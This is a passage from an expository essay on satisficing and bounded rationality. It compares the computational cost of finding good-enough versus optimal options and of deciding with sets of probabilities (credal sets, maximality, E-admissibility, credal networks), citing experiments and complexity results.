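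The calculation assumes that the agent knows the distribution of values and the cost of a look in the same units as those values, and that it learns an option's exact value by looking at it once. An appendix to Simon's 1955 paper derives the house seller's best acceptance price, which is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. To compute it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon contrasted this seller with a more bumbling one, who starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities.

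An agent that is wrong about the distribution may search forever. Suppose it believes values run from 0 to 1 but they only run from 0 to 0.8. The best level is then about 0.62, and an agent that holds out for more than 0.8 will never stop, losing 0.02 with every look. Simon's fourth step protects against this. If the agent's belief were true, it would go 20 looks without reaching 0.8 only about once in 87 searches, so a run of that length is a good reason to lower the level. But the rule does not specify how quickly to lower the level, and an agent that lowers it too fast will settle for a poor option after a little bad luck.

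In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) complained that the economist George Stigler had put the theory of search back into the framework of utility maximisation by having the agent search until the cost of searching equals its marginal return. Simon had himself shown this formal equivalence between satisficing and maximising, and he accepted that in the long run an adapting aspiration level might lead to the same choices as the best policy with search costs included. He favoured satisficing because an agent could use it with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information.

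The derivation supports stopping early, but not a looser standard for which options are acceptable. The agent with a level of 0.8 takes an option worth 0.81 if that comes first, but should take one worth 0.97 if it sees both together. As with the choice between two roads, stopping early maximises expected utility once the work of searching further is counted.

### Whether good enough is easier to find than best

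Looking at options at random works in the example because one in five is acceptable. When an option combines many smaller choices, acceptable ones may be much rarer. Fifty yes-or-no choices have 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and even if a million of these are acceptable, an agent searching at random needs about 1.1 billion looks on average. It needs a method that uses the structure of the problem, and whether a fast one exists may depend on how good an option must be to count as acceptable.

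An agent with an aspiration level v has to find an option worth at least v or establish that there is none. Suppose values are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and the agent has a fast method for doing this at any level. It can check whether some option is worth at least 500,001, then check the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Twenty checks are enough to find the best option, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So if finding the best option is NP-hard, finding an option that meets an arbitrary level is NP-hard too. This search resembles Simon's moving aspiration level, and an agent that raises its level after each success and lowers it after each failure within a single problem will end up optimising.

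Simon's 1955 paper gives the example of planning an economy within limits on labour and steel, where each limit is a linear inequality. Instead of looking for the plan with the highest pay-off, the planner can require the pay-off to exceed some amount, which adds one more inequality, and look for any plan that satisfies them all. This is simpler, but the original problem was already tractable. Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, notes that linear programs of this kind can be solved in polynomial time, so the planner can find the best plan too. If the quantities must be whole numbers, finding the best plan and finding one above an arbitrary level are both hard in general.

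Velupillai argues that satisficing should be treated as a satisfiability problem. He translates logical formulas into inequalities, so that the clause "x is true or y is false" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, where each variable is 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable if all the inequalities can hold at once. Velupillai concludes that the satisficing agent is the general case and the maximising agent a special one. But satisfiability is NP-hard, so the translation weakens the case that satisficing saves computation.

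Simon distinguished these worst-case limits from the limits that people meet in practice. In a letter to Velupillai in May 2000, he described a series of nested boundaries, the outermost of which separates what a computer could ever work out from what it could not. The next boundaries mark what is feasible in the worst case and then in the average case, and the innermost marks what people can manage in practice. He thought people spend most of their lives making decisions too complex for them to solve exactly at any of these levels, and that satisficing gets them to good-enough answers. This is compatible with the hardness results, which describe only the worst case.

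For some NP-hard problems, a fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and an agent chooses items to put in a bag so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. Suppose there are n items, each light enough to fit in the bag alone, and the agent is willing to lose a fraction ε of the best total. It rounds each item's value down to a multiple of a unit equal to ε/n times the largest value. It goes through the items one by one and records, for each rounded total, the lightest collection that reaches it. Rounding loses less than one unit per item, so the total loss is less than ε times the largest value. The best collection is worth at least as much as the most valuable item, so the loss is also less than a fraction ε of the best total.

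The record has at most about n³/ε entries. With 50 items and a permitted loss of 10%, that is 1.25 million entries, compared with 1.1 quadrillion possible collections. Reducing the permitted loss to 1% multiplies the work by ten.

Here giving up a little value saves much computation, but the agent has to set its standard relative to the best total. Suppose it instead wants a bag worth at least a fixed amount v, and the rounding method, with a permitted loss of 10%, finds one worth 95. No bag can then be worth more than about 106. If v is 95 or less, the agent has what it wants, and if v is above 106, it knows that no bag will do. Only levels between 95 and 106 remain unsettled, and a smaller permitted loss narrows that range, so the hard levels for this problem are those very close to the best achievable total.

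MAX-3SAT is different. The agent has a list of clauses and wants to satisfy as many as possible. Each clause specifies truth values for three different variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its specified value. Only one of the eight possible combinations of values violates a clause, so an agent that sets every variable by tossing a coin satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 700 out of 800. It can also guarantee 700 by fixing the variables one at a time, choosing a value each time that keeps the expected number of satisfied clauses from falling.

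The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share larger than 7/8 is NP-hard, even for lists that some assignment satisfies completely. A satisficer can therefore meet a level of 87.5% by tossing coins, but nobody has a fast general method for meeting a level of 88%.

In the travelling salesperson problem, an agent looks for the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. When any distances are allowed, no fast method can guarantee a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P equals NP. To see why, take ten cities, with roads between some pairs. Let the distance between two cities be 1 if a road joins them and 1,000 if not. A tour that uses only roads has length 10, and any other tour has length at least 1,009. A method that always found a tour within 100 times the shortest length could therefore be used to determine whether a tour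 by road exists, which is NP-hard for large numbers of cities.

The table compares what fast methods can guarantee in the worst case, assuming that P is smaller than NP.

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Linear programming | The best answer |
| Knapsack | Any chosen percentage of the best value below 100%, with moderate extra work for a smaller loss |
| Travelling salesperson on a flat map | Any chosen percentage above the shortest length, though the work may grow very fast as the margin shrinks |
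| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the clauses, and no larger fixed share |
| Travelling salesperson with arbitrary distances | No fixed multiple of the shortest length |
| Most probable explanation | No fixed probability above zero |

So premise 3 of the argument from the difficulty of the ideal calculation, that an acceptable option is easier to recognise than the best one, holds only for some problems at some levels. It holds over a wide range of levels for knapsack, up to a sharp limit for MAX-3SAT, and at no positive level for the most probable explanation, so we cannot assume it in a general defence of satisficing.

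A bounded agent can also save work by simplifying the problem. In his Nobel lecture, Simon describes a company that holds stocks of goods to keep its production steady while sales fluctuate. The exact problem often takes too much computation to solve. If the company treats all its costs as quadratic functions, the best rule becomes a simple linear formula that needs only expected sales, not the rest of the probability distribution. The company still maximises within this simplified model, but the answer is at most satisfactory for the real problem. Simon regarded this as one way of satisficing and the search for an acceptable answer in a more realistic model as another. He thought neither was better in general.

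### How people stop searching

An observer can't tell from someone's choice alone whether they satisficed. A shopper who buys the seventh-best of ten coats may have come across it first and found it good enough, or may have examined all ten and misjudged them. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, gives two predictions that can be tested with records of the search. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined every option. The value of the best option seen so far should also predict whether they keep searching.

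Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked people to choose among sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so working out each option's value took effort. Each string had three or seven operations, and each set had 10, 20 or 40 options. The researchers recorded people's final choices and how their selections changed as they thought. People often missed the largest sum. Most looked at one option at a time and stopped when they found one above a certain level, as Simon's model predicts. The researchers estimated these levels for each version of the task.

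| Number of options | Level with three operations | Level with seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

The levels are lower when the sums are longer, as the calculation of the best level predicts, because each look then takes more effort. But they also rise with the number of options, which the calculation doesn't predict. The gain from one more look depends on the distribution of values and the best option found so far, not on how many options remain. People may have expected more from a larger set because its best option is likely to be better, although that doesn't make the next option any better. They seem to have adjusted their levels sensibly to the effort of looking, but not to have found the best ones.

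Research on job search points to another departure from the calculated level. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, note that standard models imply a constant reservation wage (the lowest wage a job seeker will accept), but the evidence strongly suggests that it falls as the search goes on. Simon's moving level would produce such a fall. A maximising job seeker would also lower the reservation wage after discovering that wages are lower than expected, or as savings run out, so the fall alone does not show which explanation is correct.

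Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose among different numbers of items under time pressure. People were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at, but at first they looked at items in an order unrelated to value. Their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search, so neither model fully described their behavior.

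None of these tasks is computationally hard, because a person with enough time could look at every option. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, tested people on three NP-hard problems that differ in how well fast methods can approximate the best answer. The first was to find the shortest path between two cities without exceeding a budget. This problem is related to the knapsack problem, and near-optimal answers to it can be computed efficiently. The other two were versions of the travelling salesperson problem, one with distances from a flat map and one with random distances. The researchers classed the random-distance version as impossible to approximate well.

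Twenty-four people each attempted 24 examples of each problem. Every example had ten cities and a 90-second time limit. People earned up to a dollar per example, depending on how close they came to the best answer. The score below is the length of the best answer divided by the length of the person's answer, so 1 is perfect.

| Problem | Mean score | Share of attempts that found the best answer |
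|---|---|---|
| Shortest path within a budget | 0.87 | 56% |
| Travelling salesperson, flat map | 0.83 | 4% |
| Travelling salesperson, random distances | 0.69 | 4% |

The scores fall in the order that approximation theory suggests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that people cannot in general rely on rules of thumb to come close to the best answer. They also propose a reason why a theory about worst cases should predict average results. People use many different methods, somewhat as if they were choosing answers at random, and a random tour does worse with random distances than on a flat map. Its score falls short of 1 by an average of 0.63 with random distances and 0.45 on a flat map. The participants did much better than random tours on both problems.

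The experiment is weaker evidence about computational limits than its design suggests. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, but every example here had ten cities. Ten cities allow only 181,440 different tours, which a computer can check almost instantly. The budget problem also had much shorter answers. The best path had a length of three in 19 of its 24 examples, while a tour has to include all ten cities, so people may have done well because they had fewer decisions to make. Comparing the two versions of the salesperson problem avoids that difficulty, but a typical tour is worse when distances are random, and this could explain much of the difference in scores even if complexity played no part. The experiment measured the quality of people's answers but not their aspiration levels, so it does not show whether they satisficed.

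In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than 60 years of research and find two traditions that have had little contact. One studies risk, where the agent knows the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In this tradition, maximising is the standard and satisficing usually does worse. The other studies situations where the agent cannot work out the best option, either because the problem is intractable or because the agent cannot list everything that might happen. They argue that satisficing can do better in these situations than complex strategies, including those based on maximising. They recommend testing strategies against each other on cases that were not used to design them.

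This division helps explain why economists and psychologists disagree about satisficing, but it leaves out the effort of searching. The agent with values between 0 and 1 knew every probability and did best with a fixed level, so satisficing can be optimal under risk. Artinger and colleagues also call a problem intractable when it has too many options or states for a mind or machine to identify the best option. But a large number of options does not by itself make a problem intractable. A linear program can have infinitely many feasible plans, and a fast method still finds the best one. Even when a problem is intractable, as knapsack and MAX-3SAT are, that does not determine how good an answer the agent can reasonably require.

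### Satisficing when values have to be learned

In the search model, an agent learns what an option is worth by looking at it once. But often an option's results vary, so the agent has to try it many times to learn its worth. Researchers call this a bandit problem. In each round, the agent picks one option and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is how much less total reward it gets than if it had picked the best option every time.

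Thompson sampling is a popular method for such problems. In each round, the agent uses its current beliefs to draw a random guess of every option's value, then picks the option with the highest guess. Russo and Van Roy (2022), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, argued that this works badly when finding the best option takes much more information than finding a nearly optimal one. They proposed a version that aims for a satisfactory option instead, and showed that its advantage can be arbitrarily large when the agent values early rewards more than late ones.

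Suppose that each option pays the same amount every time, that these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there are so many options that some untried one is almost certainly better than any the agent has tried. The game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 100 rounds on average. With Thompson sampling, the agent tries a new option in every round, because it nearly always guesses that some untried option is the best. It earns an average of 0.5 per round, or 50 in total. An agent that tries new options until it finds one that pays at least 0.91, and then stays with it, earns about 91. The 0.91 threshold follows from the same reasoning as before, except that looking again now means giving up the reward from staying with a good option.

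Other researchers measure success by satisficing regret, which counts only how far each chosen option's average reward falls below a set level. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2025) presents a method that uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose a candidate option, then tests it repeatedly and keeps it as long as the evidence is consistent with its average reward being above the level. If at least one option exceeds the level, total satisficing regret stays below a constant however long the agent plays. In standard bandit problems, ordinary regret grows slowly but without limit, because an agent looking for the best option has to keep checking the alternatives. If no option exceeds the level, the method still keeps the usual guarantee for ordinary regret.

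The constant depends on how far the best option exceeds the level. The number of trials an agent needs to confirm that an option is above the level grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 takes roughly a hundredth as many trials as a margin of 0.01. As with knapsack, the demanding levels are those close to the best achievable value. But these methods save trials, which are a way of gathering evidence. An agent could need few trials and still have to compute a great deal between them, particularly if its options are combinations like tours or packed bags and proposing each candidate means solving an NP-hard problem.

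## What it costs to compute with a set of probabilities

Satisficing can save work because the agent can stop before examining every option. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the agent must compare each option with all the others across a whole credal set, so Kaarel's complaint that maximality does nothing to ease computational limits looks plausible. To test it, we can follow one decision from the initial probabilities to the final choice and compare the work involved with what a single distribution requires.

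In the earlier decision between A, B, C, D and F, the payoffs depend on whether H is true. Suppose the agent starts with a probability for H between 0.1 and 0.2, receives some evidence, and then has to choose.

### Storing the set

For one uncertain event, the agent stores two numbers instead of one. With more unknowns, the storage needed depends on how the agent represents the credal set. It can list constraints, such as "the probability of H is at least 0.1", or extreme points, which are the distributions that are not mixtures of others in the set. If the agent knows each of twenty parameters only to within an interval, 40 constraints describe the set, compared with 20 numbers for an agent with precise values. But each extreme point combines one end of every interval, so there can be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them.

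Other sets have few extreme points but need a long list of constraints. Moving a central distribution slightly in each of 20 independent directions, once forwards and once backwards, gives 40 distributions. These are the extreme points of a set that takes over a million constraints to describe. The choice between listing constraints and listing extreme points also affects later calculations, some of which are easy with one list and hard with the other.

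### Updating on the evidence

Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. An agent that started with probability p for H should now have

0.6p / (0.6p + 0.1(1 − p))

This gives 0.4 when p is 0.1 and 0.6 when p is 0.2. The result rises with p, so the agent only has to update the two endpoints to get the range of 0.4 to 0.6 from the original example. An agent with the precise probability 0.15 does the calculation once and gets about 0.51.

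*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* remarks that conditioning every member of a set on new information is in general computationally harder than conditioning one distribution, which makes the imprecise model less realistic in this respect. If the agent has a list of the set's extreme points, it only has to update those, because conditioning turns a mixture of two distributions into a mixture of their updated versions. This may still be a burden if the list has a million points. An agent that stores constraints can avoid the list by calculating only the bounds it needs, but each bound requires a new optimisation.

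The agent may also do the extra work and learn nothing. In an example from Schwarz's book, an urn contains one white ball and another that is either white or red. The agent's set contains every probability h from 0 to 1 that the other ball is white. Someone draws a white ball and puts it back. Conditioning changes h to 2h/(1 + h), which runs from 0 to 1 as h does, so the set stays the same however many white balls are drawn. An agent that started with a precise probability of ½ would reach 1,024/1,025 after ten white draws. A set ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 would lie entirely above 0.99 after the same draws, so the problem comes from including probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

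### Evaluating the options

With a single distribution, the agent calculates one expected utility per option and takes the largest. To find out whether Y rules out X under maximality, it has to solve this problem:

- Minimise the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × [u(Y, s) − u(X, s)].
- Keep every p(s) at zero or above, make them sum to 1, and satisfy every constraint that defines K.

If the minimum is above zero, Y is better than X under every distribution in K, and maximality rejects X. Finding the minimum is a linear program, because the unknown probabilities are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added.

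For example, A pays 5.5 more than C if H is true and 4.5 less if it is false. To test whether A rules out C, the agent minimises

5.5 × p(H) − 4.5 × p(not H)

with p(H) between 0.4 and 0.6 and the two probabilities summing to 1. The expression is smallest when p(H) is 0.4, where it equals 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5. So A does not rule out C. The table gives the solutions to all 20 programs. Each entry is the smallest advantage that the option in the row has over the option in the column.

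| | over A | over B | over C | over D | over F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | −2 | – | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | −1.5 | −1.5 | – | 1.5 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | – | −2.5 |
| F | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | – |

Maximality rejects D and F, the only options with a positive number in their column. The same table also gives the minimax regret choice, because an option's largest regret is the lowest number in its row with the sign reversed.

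E-admissibility needs only one program per option, but a larger one. To test X, the agent looks for probabilities that satisfy all the constraints on K and also make

the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × [u(X, s) − u(Y, s)] ≥ 0

for every alternative Y. For C, the comparison with A requires p(H) to be at most 0.45 and the comparison with B requires it to be at least 0.55. No distribution does both, so the rule rejects C.

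Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, show that more computation is needed when an agent knows only which options it would reject from certain menus. If the agent knows that at least one of two options is better than a third, but not which, it must allow for both possibilities, and its credal set may not be convex. Their method solves a separate program for each combination of possibilities, so twenty such pieces of information could require 2²⁰ programs to test one option.

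Troffaes gives the number of calculations needed for interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility when the agent has a simple list of constraints. The table also includes the other two rules for comparison.

| Rule | Calculations for n options | For 100 options | Type of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, single distribution | n | 100 | Weighted sum |
| Maximin expected utility | n | 100 | Linear program |
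| Interval dominance | 2n | 200 | Linear program |
| Maximality | n(n − 1) | 9,900 | Linear program |
| E-admissibility | n | 100 | Linear program with about n extra constraints |

Whether maximality or E-admissibility takes less time to compute depends on how quickly solving time grows with the size of a program. Suppose K has ten constraints and there are 100 options. Each maximality program then has about 10 constraints, and each E-admissibility program has about 110. If solving time is proportional to the number of constraints, E-admissibility takes about a ninth as long as maximality. If solving time grows with the cube of that number, E-admissibility takes about 13 times as long.

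Maximality takes much less computation if K has only a few extreme points and the agent has a list of them. With two extreme points and 100 options, the agent calculates 200 weighted sums and then only has to compare them. E-admissibility still requires the linear programs, because an option may be best only under a probability distribution in the interior of K.

Complete ignorance is another easy case, so a wider credal set is not always harder to use. If K contains every distribution, its extreme points each put all the probability on one state, and the agent can compare options state by state. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives an example with five stocks and three economic scenarios. One stock pays 37, 25 or 23 in the three scenarios, and another pays 35, 20 or 23. The first pays at least as much in every scenario, so an agent can discard the second without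 any probabilities.

Troffaes also suggests using interval dominance as a filter, since any option it rejects would fail the stricter rules too. If the filter uses 200 programs to reduce 100 options to ten, maximality needs only 90 more. But in the five-option example, the filter removes only D, so the total rises from 20 programs to 22.

### Finding one permitted option

These totals are for finding every permitted option, but an agent needs only one to act. It can pick any distribution in K and maximise expected utility under it. The option it finds is E-admissible by definition, so maximality permits it as well. This takes n weighted sums, the same as with a single distribution, plus the work of finding a member of K.

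An agent can therefore comply with maximality by maximising expected utility under one convenient member of the set, which need not take much more work than maximising under a precise probability. But this method doesn't save any work, and the agent chooses as if it had a precise probability. Someone who defends maximality because it reduces the demands on bounded agents needs a procedure that takes less computation than this. The method is also unavailable under maximin and minimax regret, which usually pick out one option, and it doesn't help an adviser who wants to tell a client which options are acceptable.

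### Networks of ranges

The calculations so far assume that the agent can list the states, which is impossible even for Schwarz's 50 propositions. A Bayesian network can store a single distribution without such a list. A credal network uses the same kind of diagram but gives a set of values for each conditional probability, often a range. Under strong independence, the interpretation that Mauá and Cozman (2020) review in *Thirty years of credal networks*, the network amounts to a collection of Bayesian networks, one for every way of picking a value from each set. Inference means finding the lowest and highest probabilities that these Bayesian networks give to a proposition.

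Suppose the probability of warm weather is between 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that a window is open is between 0.6 and 0.8 if it is warm, and between 0.1 and 0.3 if not. The lowest probability of an open window is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

and the highest is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The agent does two sums where a precise agent would do one. But the unknown probabilities are now multiplied together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) attributes the heavy computation that strong independence requires to this kind of non-linear optimisation.

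Loops in a diagram make inference hard even with a single distribution, so a fairer comparison uses polytrees, which are diagrams with at most one path between any two variables. Exact inference is tractable in a Bayesian polytree, but de Campos and Cozman (2005) proved in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* that it is NP-hard in a credal polytree. Inference can be hard even in credal trees, where no variable has more than one arrow leading to it. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* proves this for trees in which one variable has three possible values and all the others have two.

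If every variable in a polytree has two values, and the agent can choose from each range independently of the others, inference is tractable again. Two values help because the agent can then pass on everything it needs to about the window in two numbers, 0.35 and 0.65. If the window could be shut, ajar or open, the agent would have to keep track of a region of possible distributions, which may gain corners with every step.

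*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) extends the tractable case. If every variable has two values, the parts of the diagram with loops contain only precise probabilities, and these parts join up like a polytree, then inference is essentially as hard as in a Bayesian network of the same shape. So an agent can be imprecise about some things with little extra computation, as long as it is precise where the diagram has loops.

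Cozman and Mauá compare inference in Bayesian and credal networks of any shape in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*. Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds some threshold is PP-complete, which makes it about as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a logical formula true. For credal networks under strong independence, the problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, the agent has to search the collection for a suitable network, and checking each candidate requires solving a hard counting problem.

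This is a real increase in difficulty, but people already attempt problems in the same complexity classes with single distributions. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks* notes that NP and NP^PP also contain standard tasks for Bayesian networks, such as finding the most probable explanation of some observations. A user who accepts that difficulty in Bayesian networks has little reason to reject credal networks because of it.

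The difficulty also depends on what the agent means by independence. Strong independence requires variables to be independent in each distribution that generates the set. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker and requires only that learning about one variable leave the agent's bounds for another unchanged. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that inference under strong independence is NP-hard in trees whose variables have at most three values. Polynomial-time methods exist for trees under epistemic irrelevance, but inference in polytrees is NP-hard under that notion too. The two notions give the same predictions in networks shaped like a hidden Markov model, where a hidden state changes over time and produces an observation at each step, so the polynomial-time method works for both there.

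### Replacing the set with a finite list

An agent could try to avoid these difficulties by keeping a manageable sample of distributions. Troffaes (2009), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, calculates how large such a sample may have to be. The agent divides the possible states into finitely many cells, and the sample consists of distributions over those cells. An error of 0.1 means that every distribution in the credal set has a counterpart in the sample whose cell probabilities differ from its own by at most 0.1 in total.

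| Number of cells | Upper bound on the list, error 0.1 | Upper bound on the list, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^4.1 | 10^5.0 |
| 8 | 10^9.8 | 10^11.8 |
| 16 | 10^21.3 | 10^25.6 |
| 32 | 10^44.4 | 10^53.4 |

A precise agent with 32 cells stores at most 32 numbers. Doubling the number of cells lengthens the list far more than halving the error does, and the number of cells multiplies as the agent considers more options. If the agent wants to know the payoffs of two options to within 10% of their range, it can need 121 cells, and the bound on the list's length is then above 10¹⁷⁰.

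Troffaes proves that a good approximation of the set and the payoffs leads to approximately correct choices, but he concludes that approximating the set may not always be practical. The bounds cover every possible credal set, so a particular set may need far fewer distributions. For choices between two options, the agent only has to approximate the extreme points. In the five-option example, these are 0.4 and 0.6, and they are enough for maximality because it compares options in pairs.

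### Many options at once

Options can also become too numerous to list. In *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022) consider a program that ranks labels, such as possible topics for a news article, from most to least likely to be relevant. The program's loss is the number of pairs in which it puts an irrelevant label above a relevant one. With a single distribution, the program can find the best ranking by sorting the labels by their probability of being relevant.

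With a credal set, a naive test of maximality compares every ranking with every other. Ten labels have 3,628,800 rankings, which makes about 13 trillion ordered pairs to compare. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen show that the comparison between two rankings depends only on the pairs of labels they put in opposite orders. For each such pair, the agent needs only the difference between the two labels' probabilities. In their example with four labels, one check settles six comparisons.

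The saving is greater if each label's probability can vary within its own range regardless of the others. If a ranking puts label j above label i even though the lowest probability for i is higher than the highest for j, swapping the two reduces the expected loss under every distribution, so maximality rejects the ranking. If a ranking contains no such pair, some distribution in the set has the labels' probabilities in exactly that order, so the ranking is E-admissible. The agent can then describe all the permitted rankings by giving each label's lowest and highest probability, though listing the rankings might still take millions of lines. For other credal sets, comparing these ranges may leave in rankings that maximality would reject.

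Sequences of decisions raise the same problem because each option is a policy, which specifies an action for every state the agent might reach. Twenty states with two actions each give 2²⁰ policies. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the agent knows these probabilities, it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state without listing the policies.

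A robust Markov decision process has sets of transition probabilities, and the agent usually applies maximin expected utility. Working backwards is still possible if the sets are separate, meaning that any distribution allowed in one state can occur with any distribution allowed in another. If r is the immediate reward and V the value of a state, then

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over p in K(s, a) of [r(s, a) + the sum, over next states s′, of p(s′) × V(s′)]

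When linear constraints define K(s, a), the agent can find the minimum by solving a small linear program. If the constraints only give a range for each next state's probability, it doesn't need a linear program. It gives every next state its lowest probability, then adds the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. The total work grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

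If one unknown quantity affects several states, the problem is NP-hard. To see this, take a list of MAX-3SAT clauses and let each variable v have an unknown probability x(v), between 0 and 1, of being true. The process picks a clause at random and visits one state for each of its three variables. At each state it stops with probability x(v) if the clause contains v, or 1 − x(v) if the clause contains not-v. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if the process passes through all three states without stopping.

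The agent makes no decisions here and only has to calculate its lowest expected reward. If some assignment satisfies every clause, setting each x(v) to 1 or 0 to match it makes the expected reward zero. If no assignment does, the lowest expected reward is above zero, because the expected reward is linear in each x(v) when the others are fixed. It therefore reaches its minimum where every x(v) is 0 or 1, and at least one clause fails there. An agent that could calculate this minimum quickly could also solve satisfiability problems quickly. If each state had its own unknown, the minimum would always be zero.

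*Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* proves that specifying the sets separately does not make inference in credal polytrees tractable. An agent in a Markov decision process sees which state it is in, so it can find the worst distribution for that state without considering the others. In a credal network, many variables are hidden. A choice of distribution that lowers the final probability for one value of a hidden variable may raise it for another, so the agent has to consider the choices together.

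The rule that needs the least computation can also be different when decisions come in sequence. Interval dominance needs fewer linear programs than maximality for a single decision, but Troffaes points out that sequential problems can't be solved by working backwards under interval dominance. Since working backwards can reduce the computation exponentially, he prefers maximality and E-admissibility for these problems.

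### Sure gains in a package of bets

A single distribution also has an advantage when an agent can combine bets. Lingamneni (2013), in *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, starts from an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet costs $10 and pays $25 if X is true, and another costs $10 and pays $25 if X is false. Buying both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the agent's probability for X ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected profit between −$2.50 and $7.50, so an agent that judges the bets separately may refuse both.

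Elga concluded that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Julian Jonker replied that the agent should value the bets as a package, using a rule such as maximin. Each bet on its own has a lower expectation of −$2.50, but the pair has a lower expectation of $5, so an agent who applies maximin to the package never refuses both.

Lingamneni accepts this reply but argues that it makes rational choice intractable. Under a single distribution, the value of a package of bets is the sum of the bets' values, so the agent can judge n bets one at a time. Lower expectations do not add up in this way, so the agent may have to judge whole packages, and n bets make 2ⁿ of them.

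To prove that the problem is NP-hard, Lingamneni considers n statements, each of the form "p is true, q is false and r is true". A bookmaker sells a $1 bet on each statement that pays $(n + 1) if the statement is true. If every possible case makes at least one statement true, buying all the bets costs $n and returns at least $(n + 1). If there is a case in which none is true, any bets the agent buys lose money in that case. Under maximin, an agent whose probabilities for the basic events run from 0 to 1 should buy only if it is certain to profit. It must therefore determine whether every case makes at least one statement true, which is NP-hard.

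The comparison favors precise agents because Lingamneni assumes they already have their probabilities, which he admits is a problem. Just checking whether an agent's probabilities are consistent is NP-complete, even when they concern only statements that join two propositions with "and". If the agent stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, Cooper's hardness result applies whenever it needs to compute a probability.

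A precise agent also faces a different problem. Suppose it treats the basic events as independent, each with probability ½. Every statement then has a probability of 1/8, so each bet has an expected profit of (n + 1)/8 − 1 dollars, which is positive when n is at least 8. In that case the agent buys every bet without finding out whether a profit is certain.

Lingamneni argues that a tractable rule will miss some sure gains and that a rule that finds them all will be intractable. Maximality partly escapes this dilemma. It forbids an agent to refuse every bet when some package of bets is certain to make money. The agent can comply by choosing one distribution from its set and buying the bets with a positive expected profit under that distribution, because any package that guarantees a gain must contain at least one such bet. But the bets it buys may lose money overall, so an agent that refuses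 all risk of loss would not accept them, and the hardness result applies to that agent.

Lingamneni concludes that a rational agent should use maximin on small problems, perhaps up to 16 distinct states for an ordinary person. On larger problems, it should use the best methods it has for a reasonable time and then accept a good approximation. He thinks there is no exact point at which failing to find a sure gain stops being irrational.

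### Hard cases and exact answers

Lingamneni argues that hard cases can matter even if they are rare, because an opponent can choose them deliberately, as a bookmaker might when designing bets. This is a good reason for caution when dealing with an opponent, but most uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the weather, doesn't involve one. He also cites evidence that satisfiability problems with three variables per clause tend to be hard only when there are about 4.26 clauses for each variable. Well below that ratio, programs usually find a satisfying assignment quickly, and well above it they usually establish quickly that there is none.

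Most of the hardness results also concern exact bounds. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) reports that no algorithm can handle large credal networks exactly and that even a few nodes can be too many, but approximate methods exist. To apply maximality, an agent only needs to know whether one option's smallest advantage over another is above zero. A's smallest advantage over D is 1, so any estimate that is off by less than 1 is enough to reject D. An agent that lists every extreme point, or calculates the exact minimum for every pair of options, does more work than it would with a single distribution, and often more than the decision requires.

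## When intervals and bounds do save computation

An agent can sometimes choose between options without knowing exactly what each is worth. It can calculate rough bounds on each option's value and narrow them only if the choice depends on more precision. This is the best case for using intervals to save computation, and it applies whether the agent has a single probability distribution or a credal set.

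### Narrowing only the bounds that matter

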